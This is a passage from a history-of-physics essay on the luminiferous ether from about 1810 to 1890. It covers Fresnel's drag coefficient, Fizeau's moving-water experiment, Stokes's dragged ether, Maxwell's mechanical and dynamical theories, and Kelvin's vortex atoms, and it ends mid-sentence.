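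Transverse waves also explained why Iceland crystal splits light into two beams. The beams vibrate at right angles to each other, and the crystal transmits the two vibrations at different speeds, so it bends them by different amounts. A second crystal, given a quarter turn relative to the first, bends each beam the way the first bent the other. Newton had used this phenomenon as an argument against waves, and Young had expected it to go unexplained, but it became one of the main supports for the wave theory.

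Arago would not put his name to this conclusion, and Fresnel published it alone. In a footnote to the prize memoir, Fresnel explained that his diffraction theory did not depend on the change. The calculations require the vibrations in a set of waves to have the same direction, which may be along the ray or across it. The success of the diffraction theory, including the bright spot, was therefore not evidence of which kind of vibration light is, and so not evidence of what kind of material was vibrating.

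### A solid that planets can cross

A fluid cannot carry transverse waves through its interior. When one layer of water slides past the next, nothing pulls it back. A solid does pull back, and this stiffness against a change of shape, called rigidity, drives the wave. Its speed is

speed = √(rigidity / density).

In steel, transverse waves travel at about 3 kilometres per second. Light is 100,000 times as fast, so the ether's ratio of rigidity to density had to be 10 billion times that of steel. The speed of light fixes only this ratio, so the ether did not have to be stiffer than steel, as popular accounts claim. An ether 10 billion times less dense than steel would be as rigid as steel, and an even less dense one would be softer. Newton's ether had left the density open in the same way. But even at a very low density, it remained odd that planets could move through a solid for thousands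 of years without tearing it or slowing down.

A second problem was that solids carry longitudinal waves as well as transverse ones. When a transverse wave strikes a boundary at a slant, as light can when it enters glass, some of its energy should ordinarily go into a longitudinal wave, but nobody had seen any sign of one in light.

The French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy treated the ether as a lattice of particles that attract and repel one another, and produced several versions from 1830 onwards. In one, he eliminated the longitudinal wave by giving the ether a negative resistance to compression, which reduces the wave's speed to zero. The English mathematician George Green objected that such a medium would be unstable, since a slight squeeze would make it go on shrinking. He instead proposed an ether that resists compression so strongly that the longitudinal wave is almost infinitely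 fast and carries off little energy. Green's ether was stable, but it gave the wrong brightness for one of the two polarizations of light reflected from glass. The error was worst for strongly refracting materials.

In 1839 the Irish mathematician James MacCullagh worked backward from the laws of optics to a medium that would produce them, and found that it must resist rotation. An ordinary solid resists being bent out of shape, but any small piece of it can turn freely if its surroundings turn with it. MacCullagh's medium can be distorted freely, but turning any piece of it takes energy. It carries no longitudinal waves, and it gives the correct laws for reflection and for light in crystals. Its equations have the same form as the ones Maxwell later found for light in empty space. But no known material behaves like this, and George Stokes later objected that a piece of the medium would be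 subject to a twisting force with nothing to balance it.

Of the replies, only Stokes's directly addressed how planets could move through a solid ether. He pointed to materials that behave as solids or fluids depending on how quickly something disturbs them. Pitch shatters under a hammer but flows if left for long enough. Water with a lot of glue in it sets to a stiff jelly, while water with less glue makes a jelly so thin that it closes up again after being cut. Stokes suggested that the ether lies far along this scale from stiff to thin. Light reverses its vibration about every 10⁻¹⁵ seconds, while the earth takes about seven minutes to move its own diameter, some 400 million billion times as long. The ether could therefore respond to light as a solid and still flow around the earth.

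The comparison with pitch and jelly was useful because it showed that the two demands did not contradict each other, but it did not show that the ether behaved like those materials. Pitch and jelly resist slow motion a little, whereas the ether had to offer no resistance to it. Nobody had measured, or knew how to measure, the ether's response at any speed between a planet's and a light wave's.

Cauchy may not have needed to believe in his own ether. The historian Jed Buchwald, whom Torretti quotes, argues that even someone chiefly interested in differential equations for light had reason to use a molecular ether, because through most of the 1830s there was "no route at all to the mathematics" without one. Physicists knew how to write equations for particles and forces, and an ether made of particles let them apply that knowledge to light. This was a good reason to work with the hypothesis,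 but it was not evidence that the hypothesis was true. According to Torretti, Cauchy's constructions gave dispersion (the spreading of light into colours) and double refraction, but little else.

### Foucault's race between air and water

By the time Léon Foucault compared the speeds of light in air and water in 1850, most physicists already accepted the wave theory of light. Lahaye, Labastie and Mathevet (2012), in *Fizeau's "aether-drag" experiment in the undergraduate laboratory*, write that physicists had long considered such a measurement a crucial test. The wave theory predicts that light travels through water at about 225,000 kilometres per second, while the emission theory predicts about 400,000.

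Foucault compared the speeds of light in air and water without measuring either one. He reflected light off a rapidly spinning mirror onto a fixed mirror, which sent it back. By the time the light returned, the spinning mirror had turned a little, so the image landed slightly to one side, and a longer travel time moved it farther. He arranged two such paths, one through air and one through a tube of water. Light takes about 20 billionths of a second to cross three metres of air and return. For the same distance in water, the wave theory predicts about 27 billionths of a second and the emission theory about 15. The image that had come through water was displaced farther, as the wave theory predicted. Hippolyte Fizeau soon got the same result.

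Duhem objected that the slower speed of light in water refuted the particle theory only in combination with Newton's account of refraction, and he was logically correct. James (1984) gives this some historical support, since there were many versions of each theory but critics of one side seldom distinguished them. Still, the emission theory that people were defending in 1850 required light to travel faster in water, which it does not. The result meant much less for the ether. The slowing of light in water by the factor n concerns its speed and wavelength, and is equally true in modern physics, which has no ether.

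### What a successful prediction is worth

Since the eighteenth century, critics had complained that hypotheses about invisible things could be adjusted to fit any facts. William Whewell, a historian who championed the wave theory, replied that a theory can earn belief by predicting facts that nobody has yet observed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), he reasoned that luck cannot explain a correct prediction of something surprising, so the theory behind it must be true.

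Whewell had a better example than the bright spot. In 1832 the Irish mathematician William Rowan Hamilton was studying Fresnel's equations for crystals with two special directions, called optic axes, and found that a thin ray entering such a crystal in the right direction should spread into a hollow cone. No one had seen or suspected such an effect. Hamilton's friend Humphrey Lloyd looked for the cone and found it. Whewell adds that its polarization followed an unusual law that also agreed with the theory.

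Whewell contrasted this record with that of the emission theory, which "required new machinery" for each new class of facts. The contrast is fair to Fresnel's optics but much less fair as a defence of the ether, which had also acquired new machinery, including rigidity, a way of suppressing longitudinal waves, and jelly-like behaviour. Cauchy, Green and MacCullagh mostly tried to recover laws of light that Fresnel had already found. Fresnel's partial drag, his proposal that moving glass carries light along with part of its speed, was an unusual claim about the ether and matter because experimenters could check it.

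By 1850, the evidence for the ether was indirect. Observation strongly supported the claim that light is a wave, and nearly everyone took it as obvious that a wave needs a medium. No experiment had tested this assumption, and as far as Torretti knows, nobody at the time doubted it.

John Stuart Mill saw the gap and used the wave theory of light as his example in *System of Logic* (1843). He thought fulfilled predictions were well suited to impress "the ignorant vulgar" but should not much impress scientists. As a general claim, this is wrong, since Hamilton's cone tested Fresnel's equations much more severely than another fact they had been designed to fit. But Mill's point about the ether was more exact. If light obeys the laws of an elastic medium in many respects, it is not very surprising that it obeys them in one more. Twenty such successes, he argued, would show only that the laws of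 light are partly the same as those of an elastic fluid, not that the fluid exists.

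## 1810 to 1874: tests with moving bodies, and why they found nothing

Experimenters looked for effects of the earth's motion on light before most physicists believed in the ether. François Arago tried in 1810, while he still thought that light consisted of particles. Others tried over the next sixty years with tubes of water, crystals and diffraction. Every experiment that relied on the earth's motion found no effect. Hippolyte Fizeau pumped water through tubes instead and did find an effect, close to the size that Fresnel's theory of the ether predicted.

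### Arago's prism

Arago suspected that light from different stars might arrive at different speeds. Aberration could hardly show this, because light travelling a twentieth faster than usual would change the angle by only one arcsecond, too little for the instruments of the time. A prism was more sensitive. On the emission theory, glass adds a fixed amount to the square of the particles' speed, so it bends fast particles less than slow ones. If the speed at which the light meets the glass rises by a fraction v/c, the refractive index falls by

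(n² − 1)/n × v/c,

which is about 0.00008 for ordinary glass and the earth's orbital speed. A thin prism turns light through about n − 1 times its own angle, so a prism of 24 degrees should turn it about 7 arcseconds less. Arago's own figure was 6.

The earth's motion supplied the change of speed. A star that is due south at six in the morning lies roughly ahead of the earth in its orbit, and one that is due south at six in the evening lies roughly behind. The earth moves toward the light from the first star and away from the light from the second, so the two deviations should differ by twice 6 arcseconds. Ferraro and Sforza report in *Arago (1810)* that Arago expected differences of 12 arcseconds from his observations in March. In October he used a larger prism and expected 28. This prism covered half of the telescope's main lens, so he could see each star both directly and through the glass.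 He found the same deviation for every star, apart from slight differences that followed no pattern.

Weinstein (2025), in *From Drag to Invariance*, argues that the effect was far too small for Arago's instruments, but this is hard to reconcile with the figures. An angle of 28 arcseconds was large for an astronomer in 1810. Eighty years earlier, Bradley had kept nearly all his errors below 2 arcseconds, although he had a specialised instrument.

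Arago saved the emission theory by supposing that stars send out particles at many speeds, but that the eye responds only to those that reach it at nearly one speed. The earth's motion would then change which particles a person sees, but not how the prism bends the visible ones. He had some evidence for this, since William Herschel had recently found invisible heat rays beyond the red end of the spectrum, and others had found invisible chemical rays beyond the violet. Arago suggested that these were the particles outside the visible range of speeds. Fresnel called the idea "a rather strange hypothesis, difficult to accept".

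In 1810, the result of Arago's experiment was a problem for the emission theory of light, and Arago did not mention the ether. The subtitle of Ferraro and Sforza's paper calls it the first experimental result against the ether, but that is a judgement in hindsight. Arago eventually asked Fresnel whether waves could explain the result more simply, and Fresnel replied in a published letter in 1818.

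### The ether inside glass

The wave theory had its own version of the problem. If the earth moves through the ether at 30 kilometres per second, so does a prism on the earth, and light should pass through the glass faster or slower, and bend by a different amount, depending on the direction of the motion. Fresnel rejected the easy solution, that the earth carries the surrounding ether along and a prism on the ground is at rest in it, because he could not then explain aberration. To explain aberration, he needed the ether to stream through the whole planet and pick up no more than about a hundredth of the planet's speed. But he also needed refraction on the moving earth to follow the ordinary law.

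He met both requirements by supposing that transparent bodies carry along some of the ether inside them. He assumed that the ether is equally elastic everywhere, which makes the speed of light vary as 1/√density. Since light travels n times more slowly in glass, the ether there must be n² times as dense:

ρ′ = n²ρ,

where ρ is the ether's density outside and ρ′ its density inside. Fresnel then assumed that a moving body takes along only the excess, ρ′ − ρ, and leaves the rest at rest. Finally, he assumed that the waves share the average motion of all the ether in the body, moving and stationary together. If the body moves at speed v, that average is

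(ρ′ − ρ)/ρ′ × v = (1 − 1/n²) v.

The fraction f = 1 − 1/n² is Fresnel's coefficient. It is 0.44 for water (n = 1.333), 0.56 for glass with n = 1.5, and about 0.0006 for air. Light moving with a current of water should therefore travel at c/n plus 44 per cent of the water's speed.

The argument is odd because it requires two kinds of ether in the same piece of glass, one fixed to the glass and one that does not move with it. George Stokes, who preferred a different theory for the earth as a whole, showed in 1846 that the same formula follows if all the ether in the glass moves together. Ether flows in at the front of the moving glass and out at the back. Because it is n² times as dense inside, it passes through at only v/n² relative to the glass. Relative to the ether outside, it therefore moves forward at v − v/n², which is Fresnel's result.

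### Why the earth's motion cancels out

Fresnel's coefficient hides the earth's motion from a very large class of experiments. The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose that light crosses a length L of some transparent material in the direction in which the material is moving through the ether at speed v. The light's speed through the ether is c/n + (1 − 1/n²)v. The material is itself moving at v, so the light's speed relative to the material is

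c/n + (1 − 1/n²)v − v = c/n − v/n².

Janssen (2013), in *The drag coefficient from Fresnel to Laue*, gives the same expression. The time to cross is therefore

L / (c/n − v/n²) ≈ Ln/c + Lv/c²,

leaving out terms of the size of v²/c². The first term is the time the light would take if the material were at rest. The second is the effect of the motion, and it does not contain n. A metre of water, a metre of glass and a metre of empty space all add the same delay, about 3 × 10⁻¹³ seconds at the earth's orbital speed. If the light travels the other way, the delay becomes an equal gain. If it travels at a slant, only the part of its path that lies along the direction of motion counts.

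Suppose an experimenter splits a beam at a point A and brings the halves together again at B. Even if one half goes straight through air and the other zigzags through prisms and tubes of water, both cover the same net distance in the direction of the earth's motion, because both start at A and end at B. The motion therefore delays both by the same amount, so the delays around any closed path add up to zero and the fringes don't move.

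The same reasoning covers refraction. Between two points, light takes a route that needs less time than those close to it, a rule that goes back to the French mathematician Pierre de Fermat. Adding an equal delay to every route does not change which is quickest, so light bends in a moving prism as it would in one at rest, which is what Arago found.

Only Fresnel's value, f = 1 − 1/n², achieves this. With any other fraction f, the delay in a length L, n²(1 − f)Lv/c², differs from one material to another. The German physicist Wilhelm Veltmann wrote in 1873 that Fresnel's hypothesis was "nothing more than the necessary and sufficient condition" for the ordinary laws to hold in moving bodies (quoted in Janssen and Stachel, *The Optics and Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies*, 2004).

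The instruments were sensitive enough to detect the earth's motion if its effects had not cancelled. If moving water did not carry light along at all, the earth's motion would put light that crossed a metre of water about 150 wavelengths out of step with light that crossed a metre of air. An observer who could see interference fringes could have detected a small fraction of that shift. The proof of the cancellation does not cover light timed one way against an independent clock, or the much smaller terms in v²/c².

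### Stokes's ether, which moves with the earth

Stokes found it hard to believe that the earth could pass through a solid without disturbing it. In 1845 he proposed that the earth drags the ether with it, so that the ether moves at the earth's full speed at the ground, more slowly higher up, and not at all far out in space. Arago's prism would then have been at rest relative to the ether around it, so he would have found no effect from the earth's motion.

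This left aberration unexplained, because a telescope at rest in the surrounding ether should not need to be tilted. Stokes proposed that starlight changes direction on its way down to the telescope.

Suppose that the light comes straight down in flat, horizontal wave fronts while the earth moves to the right. Wherever the ether is sinking, it carries the front down with it. If it sinks faster on the right than on the left, the front tips. How much it tips depends on how the ether's vertical speed changes from left to right. Stokes assumed that no small portion of the ether spins, a condition that physicists call irrotational flow. The change in vertical speed from left to right then has to match the change in sideways speed from top to bottom. Each small step down therefore tips the front by the change in the ether's sideways speed over that step, divided by c. The ether's sideways speed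 grows from zero in deep space to v at the ground, so the tips add up to

total tilt = v/c.

This is Bradley's angle, however the ether's speed builds up in between. The star appears ahead of its true place by the right amount, even though the telescope is at rest in the ether around it.

Stokes's argument is ingenious, but it depends on a flow that cannot exist. He treated the ether as incompressible when it moves slowly around a planet. In 1886 the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz showed that such an ether cannot be free of spin everywhere and also be at rest relative to the whole surface of the earth. The ether can neither pile up against the ground nor leave a gap behind it, so the earth's motion fixes how the ether moves towards and away from the surface. For an incompressible fluid without spin, this determines the rest of the flow, including the motion along the surface. Such a fluid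 slips past the sides of a moving ball at one and a half times the ball's speed. At some places on the earth the ether would therefore move past the ground at 45 kilometres per second, faster than if the earth had not disturbed it.

*How the Michelson and Morley Experiment Was Reinterpreted by Special Relativity* (Cassini and Levinas, 2024) describes Stokes's ether as a viscous fluid that the earth drags along in layers, and calls the absence of rotation extremely implausible. Layers that slide over one another make a fluid rotate. Max Planck later suggested dropping the assumption that the ether is incompressible and supposing that gravity compresses it around the earth. But the ether would then have to be about 50,000 times as dense at the ground as in space without any change in the speed of light, and neither Lorentz nor Planck thought this likely.

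### Fizeau's moving water

Fizeau saw that moving a transparent body in the laboratory could settle the question Arago's experiment had left open. In a paper also translated as *Hypotheses on Luminous Ether*, he wrote that the ether inside a moving body might move with it completely, not at all, or in part, as Fresnel supposed. He reported that some physicists thought Fresnel's idea "too extraordinary to be admitted without direct proofs" (1860 translation, *On the Effect of the Motion of a Body upon the Velocity*).

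In 1851 Fizeau laid two glass tubes side by side, each 1.4875 metres long and 5.3 millimetres wide inside. Compressed air drove water through them in opposite directions at up to 7.059 metres per second, about a forty-millionth of the speed of light. Sunlight passed through two slits, and one beam entered each tube. At the far end a lens and mirror sent each beam back through the other tube, so one beam travelled with the current in both tubes and the other against it. The beams then met and formed fringes.

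Sending both beams round the same loop doubled the effect and removed the worst source of error. A slight difference in temperature or pressure between the tubes could have shifted the fringes more than the current did, but each beam passed through both tubes, so any such difference affected them equally. When Fizeau changed the conditions in one tube to check this, the fringes did not move.

If the water, moving at speed u, adds a fraction f of its speed to the light, the beams arrive apart in time by

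2L/(c/n − fu) − 2L/(c/n + fu) ≈ 4Ln²fu/c².

Multiplying by c and dividing by the wavelength gives the shift as a fraction of one band. The shift is proportional to n² if f = 1 and to n² − 1 with Fresnel's f. For water, Fresnel's f makes the shift 2.3 times smaller.

| What the water does to the ether | Fraction f | Shift Fizeau calculated |
|---|---|---|
| Carries none of it | 0 | 0 |
| Carries the excess, as Fresnel supposed | 0.44 | 0.20 of a band |
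| Carries all of it | 1 | 0.46 of a band |
| Average of 19 measurements | – | 0.23 of a band |

The measurements ranged from 0.167 to 0.307. Fizeau also gave the shift when he reversed the current, which was twice as large, 0.46. Full drag happens to predict 0.46 for a current in one direction, so a reader could mistake this result for confirmation of full drag. On reversal, full drag would have given 0.92.

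Observers can easily misjudge small shifts when they know what to expect, so Fizeau varied the width of the bands, the speed of the water and the scale in his eyepiece to avoid knowing in advance what he ought to read. His average was 15 per cent above Fresnel's prediction. He thought this was because the light passed through the middle of the tube, where water flows faster than near the walls, and he had measured only the average flow. Nobody had worked out the correction for tubes, so he made a reasonable guess based on the one for open canals, which raised the prediction to between 0.22 and 0.24. He had also tried moving air and had seen no shift, which agreed with Fresnel's tiny coefficient for air.

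Albert Michelson and Edward Morley removed most of the doubt in 1886. *Influence of Motion of the Medium on the Velocity of Light* described Fizeau's experiment as the only earlier work of any consequence on the question. Fizeau had to take his readings in a hurry, but Michelson and Morley used wider tubes and a large tank that kept the water flowing steadily for about three minutes. Their fringes were so stable that holding a lighted match in the path of the light did not displace the centre of the pattern. They found f = 0.434, with a possible error of 0.02, compared with 0.437 from Fresnel's formula. Lahaye and colleagues have since repeated the experiment with a cheap laser, copper pipes and tap water, and found good agreement.

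Fizeau's result was a serious problem for Stokes. His theory had appealed mainly because it explained Arago's prism result without Fresnel's coefficient, and he now needed the coefficient for water. The result did not refute his theory, because a planet might drag the ether around it even though a tube of water does not. But Stokes now needed two kinds of drag, while Fresnel needed only one.

### More searches for the earth's motion

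Several people, including James Clerk Maxwell, looked for the earth's motion through the ether without knowing that Fresnel's theory predicted they would not detect it. Janssen and Stachel relate that Maxwell did a refraction experiment, found nothing, and sent a paper on it to Stokes in 1864. Stokes told him about the work of Arago and Fresnel, and Maxwell withdrew the paper.

In 1868 the Dutch astronomer Martinus Hoek designed an experiment that shows the cancellation clearly. He sent two beams in opposite directions round a loop, with still water along one side and air along the opposite side. One beam went through the water in the direction of the earth's motion and returned through the air, while the other took the reverse path. If water did not carry light along, the beams should have ended up 7/600 of a millimetre out of step, more than twenty wavelengths, and dark bands should have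 crossed the spectrum, but Hoek saw none. With Fresnel's coefficient, each beam loses a time Lv/c² on one side of the loop and gains it back on the other.

In 1871 George Airy, the British Astronomer Royal, filled a telescope with water to measure the aberration of starlight. Roger Boscovich had proposed this in the eighteenth century as a test of the particle theory, in which light should go faster in water and aberration should shrink. In the wave theory, light travels more slowly in water, so if the water did not carry it along, aberration should grow to n² times its usual size, or about 36 arcseconds instead of 20.5. Airy found the usual angle, as Fresnel had predicted in his 1818 letter.

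Weinstein argues that the water could never have mattered, because the direction of the starlight is set before it enters the telescope. This is true if light obeys the ordinary law of refraction for an observer moving with the telescope. In a stationary-ether theory, the law holds for an observer at rest in the ether, and the theory needs something more to make it hold for the moving observer too. Janssen and Stachel show that Fresnel's coefficient does this, and that without it the light would land in a different place.

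Between 1872 and 1874 the French physicist Éleuthère Mascart tested nearly all the remaining optical phenomena, including diffraction and the double refraction of crystals, using both sunlight and artificial light. The earth's motion had no appreciable effect on any of them. In 1874 he concluded, in Lahaye and colleagues' translation, that these phenomena do not reveal the absolute motion of a body and that "only *relative* motions can be attained". Janssen and Stachel call this an optical form of the principle of relativity. Mascart reached it thirty-one years before Einstein made relativity a general principle, but he did not take it as a reason to give up the ether.

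### A formula without an agreed explanation

By then most specialists accepted Fresnel's formula, but many doubted his account of the ether behind it, partly because of colour. Water slows violet light more than red, with refractive indices of about 1.344 and 1.331. Physicists had originally taken the index in the formula to be an average for starlight, but Veltmann showed that the formula has to hold for each colour separately, since otherwise the earth's motion would be detectable in some colours. Moving water must then carry violet light along at 44.6 per cent of the water's speed and red light at 43.6 per cent.

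Fresnel's coefficient depends on the refractive index, so it differs slightly for red and violet light. The speed of light in moving water can vary with color, but the ether in the water cannot move at two speeds at once. Crystals made the problem worse. Mascart found that the coefficient holds separately for each of the two rays that a doubly refracting crystal produces. Iceland crystal has indices of about 1.66 and 1.49, which give fractions of 0.64 and 0.55. On Fresnel's picture, the crystal would have to drag different amounts of ether for the two rays.

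Fresnel had derived the formula by assuming that the density of the ether explains refraction, and this assumption was also failing. Janssen reports that physicists gave up such theories because these theories could not account for materials whose refractive index, in part of the spectrum, falls towards the violet instead of rising. From the 1870s physicists explained refraction by the response of small particles inside matter to the passing light. They kept Fresnel's formula after giving up his argument for it. Mascart correctly remarked that other hypotheses could lead to the same formula. Stokes had already proposed one in 1846, Lorentz derived the formula in 1892 from an ether that does not move at all, and relativity later gave it with no ether.

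### Prediction or protection?

Fresnel's hypothesis was ad hoc in 1818, as Cassini and Levinas say, because he chose it to account for a result he already knew. But it also predicted how much faster light should travel in a moving stream of water, with nothing left to adjust once the refractive index was known. Experimenters could have found no effect, or more than twice the predicted one. In 1851 Fizeau found roughly the predicted effect, which makes the hypothesis look like good science in retrospect. Michelson and Morley later confirmed the prediction to within their measurement error.

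Cassini and Levinas credit Airy as well as Fizeau with independent confirmation. Airy's result deserves less weight because Stokes's theory also predicted that water in the telescope would make no difference, as did anyone who had concluded from Arago's result that the earth's motion never affects refraction. Fizeau's experiment, unlike Airy's, could tell these views apart. In *The birth of special relativity*, Reignier draws a related distinction between Fizeau's direct measurement of the coefficient and the indirect tests by Hoek and Airy, who looked for an effect that would appear only if its value were wrong.

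The same hypothesis also protected the ether. Before Fresnel, a stationary ether implied that a prism should reveal the earth's motion, so a critic could have counted each failure to detect it against the theory. Once Fresnel's hypothesis was added, the theory implied that all these searches would fail. Hoek, Airy and Mascart therefore tested Fresnel's coefficient severely, but they could find evidence against the ether itself only if the coefficient was wrong. Their null results supported the ether only in the sense that it had survived them, since a world with no ether, in which only relative motion matters, would have given the same results.

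Physicists in 1874 had no worked-out theory of light without an ether, and such a theory would also have had to explain aberration and Fizeau's experiment with moving water. They were more careful than the usual story suggests, since many of them used Fresnel's formula without accepting the mechanism he proposed for it. But they did not doubt that light travelled through some kind of ether, and none of these experiments gave them reason to doubt it.

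Fresnel's coefficient cancels the effects proportional to v/c but leaves those proportional to v²/c², so the theory still predicted that a sensitive enough instrument would detect the earth's motion. The ether wind was therefore testable in principle throughout these decades, but in 1874 no instrument could measure so small an effect. By contrast, the eighteenth-century writers who proposed a new variety of ether for every phenomenon could have explained any result.

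## 1846 to 1890: how belief in the ether directed research

In 1846 Michael Faraday, the English experimenter who had discovered how to generate electric currents with magnets, proposed that light might be a wave that needs no ether. He offered the idea as speculation at the end of a lecture at the Royal Institution in London, where he was filling in at short notice, and then wrote it up in a letter for publication.

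Iron filings scattered around a magnet settle into curves along its lines of force. In *Thoughts on Ray Vibrations*, Faraday treated these lines as real things that fill space, and suspected that atoms are only the points from which they spread. If one of two bodies joined by a line moves sideways, the line shifts too. If the shift takes time to travel along the line, it is a sideways wave, as polarized light requires. Faraday wrote that his view "endeavors to dismiss the aether, but not the vibration."

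Faraday also argued that the ether was already close to being nothing but force. Its believers gave it no weight or solidity, and described its particles as almost infinitely small and its elasticity as almost infinitely strong. He asked what was left of it except the force.

The idea met with considerable scepticism, according to Longair (2015), in *'…a paper …I hold to be great guns'*. In May, Airy wrote to Faraday that he had sent off two papers about Faraday's work. One gave the mathematics of an effect Faraday had discovered the year before, in which a magnet rotates the polarization of light passing through glass. The other commented on the letter, "dissenting much".

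Airy could write equations for the magnetic effect, but Faraday had offered none for vibrating lines. Fresnel's theory of waves in an ether predicted where each dark band would fall, while Faraday's idea did not yet predict a speed, a fringe or an angle of refraction. Faraday knew of no measurement showing whether a disturbance takes time to travel along a line. He called his ideas "the shadow of a speculation" and regretted not having kept them back for longer study and perhaps rejection. According to Torretti, everyone else seems to have regarded lines of force as aids to calculation and not as physical things. Physicists in 1846 therefore had good reason to keep working with the ether, although Faraday had shown that light waves did not obviously require one.

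### Maxwell's three theories

Maxwell set out to turn Faraday's lines into mathematics, and published his first attempt in 1856. A line of force shows which way the force pushes a small charge or magnetic pole, but not how hard. Maxwell replaced the lines with narrow tubes carrying an imaginary fluid that cannot be compressed. The fluid has to speed up where a tube narrows, so its speed can represent the strength of the force. If S cubic metres of fluid pour out of a point every second and spread evenly, they cross a sphere of area 4πr² at distance r, and

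speed = S / 4πr².

At twice the distance the fluid moves a quarter as fast, and the force from an electric charge weakens in the same way. Maxwell described the fluid as "merely a collection of imaginary properties" that made the theorems easier to grasp, and warned that it was not real or even hypothetical. The argument used this imaginary fluid and did not involve the ether.

In 1861 and 1862 Maxwell proposed a mechanism in the ether. He filled all space with tiny cells that spin around the lines of magnetic force, faster where the force is stronger. Two neighbouring cells that spin the same way would rub, because their surfaces move in opposite directions where they touch. He therefore put small wheels between them, as engineers do between two gears that must turn the same way, and identified the wheels with particles of electricity. In a metal the wheels can travel, and their movement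 is an electric current. When a current in one wire changes, it alters the spin of the cells around it, the change passes from cell to cell, and the wheels in a second wire start to move. Faraday had discovered thirty years earlier that a changing current in one wire produces a current in another.

The new physics came from asking what happens in insulators and in empty space. Maxwell assumed that the wheels there cannot travel but can shift a little and spring back. While an electric force is changing, the wheels are moving, and this amounts to a brief current that nobody had included in the equations. A medium that springs back and also has inertia carries waves. In modern notation the speed of these waves is

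c = 1/√(ε₀μ₀),

where ε₀ comes from the force between electric charges and μ₀ from the force between currents. With today's values, ε₀ = 8.854 × 10⁻¹² and μ₀ = 1.257 × 10⁻⁶, the speed is about 300,000 kilometres per second.

Maxwell finished the calculation at his country house and had to return to London to look up the measurements. The German physicists Wilhelm Weber and Rudolf Kohlrausch had compared the electric repulsion of a stored charge with its magnetic effect when it flows, without using any light. Their result gave a wave speed of 310,740 kilometres per second, only about 1.3 per cent below the 314,858 that Fizeau had measured for light. Both figures were several per cent too high. Maxwell concluded that we "can scarcely avoid the inference" that light is a wave in the same medium that produces electricity and magnetism.

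The ether's greatest contribution to physics was to lead Maxwell to the displacement current, which he found by imagining an elastic medium. Without that current, his equations give no waves. Textbooks now derive the same term without a medium, from the conservation of electric charge. The agreement between the calculated speed of the waves and the measured speed of light was strong evidence that light and electricity are connected, but it did not support the particular cells and wheels in Maxwell's model of the medium.

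Maxwell soon stopped relying on them. In 1867 he told his friend Peter Guthrie Tait, a Scottish physicist, that his mechanism resembled the true one about as closely as a clockwork model of the planets resembles the solar system. By then he had published *A Dynamical Theory of the Electromagnetic Field*, which he read to the Royal Society in December 1864 and which describes no mechanism at all. He assumed only that the medium stores energy of motion, T, and elastic energy, U, and that it obeys a general law of mechanics known as Hamilton's principle:

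δ∫(T − U) dt = 0.

This means that if T − U is added up over the time a system takes to get from one state to another, a slight change in the path makes no difference to the total. The law holds for any mechanical system, whatever its parts. Maxwell later compared this to men pulling ropes that pass through a ceiling to machinery they cannot see. By testing how the ropes respond, they can learn to predict everything the ropes will do without knowing what the machinery is.

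This theory also removed the lengthwise wave that had troubled Cauchy and Green. Maxwell showed that his equations allow only sideways waves.

Maxwell still believed in the ether. He reasoned that a substance that can carry light can probably move in other ways too, and that some of those movements might appear as electricity and magnetism. In the abstract of his paper, he cited William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, who had argued that a magnet could not rotate polarized light unless the ether near it was moving. But Faraday had found the rotation in materials such as glass and water, and physicists now attribute it to the magnet's effect on the electrons in those materials.

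Torretti suggests that Maxwell was also motivated by the hope of explaining electric charge as something the ether does, rather than as a basic property of matter. That hope failed in the 1890s, when Lorentz and the Irish physicist Joseph Larmor introduced charged particles into the theory and J. J. Thomson (no relation to Kelvin) identified the electron.

### Kelvin's test

Many British physicists still wanted a mechanism after Maxwell had done without one. In his 1884 Baltimore lectures, Kelvin said that the test of whether we understand a subject in physics is "Can we make a mechanical model of it?" He also told the audience not to listen to anyone who called the ether merely an ideal way of putting things, because he believed there was real matter between us and the remotest stars.

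The Irish physicist George Francis FitzGerald built one of the best-known models, a board of wheels with rubber bands linking each wheel to its neighbours. When all the wheels turn at the same speed, the bands are not strained. When one turns faster than the next, the band between them stretches on one side and goes slack on the other. The turning represents magnetism and the strain represents electric force. The English physicist Oliver Lodge used cogwheels. Torretti also lists John Henry Poynting's ether of turbines and springs, and a paddlewheel ether by FitzGerald.

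These models helped people picture Maxwell's equations, and FitzGerald's did this well, but they were weak as theories of what the ether is made of. Maxwell had already pointed out in his *Treatise on Electricity and Magnetism* that if one mechanism can produce a given set of connected motions, infinitely many can. Henri Poincaré made the same point about electricity, arguing that once someone has found suitable expressions for the kinetic and potential energy, infinitely many mechanisms fit them. Two models that both gave Maxwell's equations would agree about every electrical experiment, so no such experiment could show which was right.

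The most ambitious model was the vortex sponge, a frictionless fluid full of tiny whirls whose spinning makes it stiff enough to carry light. FitzGerald and the English physicist William Hicks published versions in 1885, and Kelvin followed in 1887. Kelvin could not show that his fluid would carry the waves, and asked for the Scottish verdict of "not proven". In an 1890 lecture, FitzGerald extended the idea beyond light, suggesting that if matter consists of rings whirling in the same fluid, then "ether, matter, gold, air, wood, brains, are but different motions".

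### Atoms as smoke rings

The rings were Kelvin's idea. Kragh (2002), in *The Vortex Atom*, traces it to a theorem that the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz published in 1858. Helmholtz considered a fluid with no friction and a thin tube of it spinning about its own length. He proved that the tube can never come to an end inside the fluid, so it must close into a ring or reach the boundary. He also proved that its strength never changes:

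(cross-section of the tube) × (rate of spin) = constant.

If the tube is squeezed to half its cross-section, it spins twice as fast. Nothing in the fluid can create or destroy it.

In January 1867 Tait showed Kelvin a box that shot out smoke rings. Kelvin saw at once that an indestructible ring would make an excellent atom, and he presented the theory in Edinburgh the next month. Chemists then pictured atoms as infinitely hard lumps. Kelvin called this a "monstrous assumption" because it assumed the permanence of matter instead of explaining it. A ring can also vibrate, which might explain why each element gives off light of particular colours. Sodium's spectrum has two yellow lines very close together, so Kelvin suggested that its atom might be two nearly equal rings linked like a chain. He did not at first identify the fluid containing the rings with the ether, though others often did later.

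More than a dozen British mathematicians and physicists, most of them trained at Cambridge, worked on vortices over the next 25 years. Much of their writing was pure mathematics. In an 1894 paper on two vortex rings travelling in the same direction, the Cambridge mathematician Augustus Love mentioned atoms only to say that such motion might conceivably matter for radiation and chemistry.

Tait began to classify knots to find out how many kinds of atom the theory allowed. The light from an element contains many colours, and a simple ring has too few suitable vibrations to produce them, so real atoms would have to be complicated knots. This made him wonder where the simpler atoms were, and why there were not far more elements. His classification helped to found a branch of mathematics.

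### What happened when the rings met experiment

Gases provided the clearest test. A thin ring of radius R, made from a tube of radius a, moves through the fluid at a speed of

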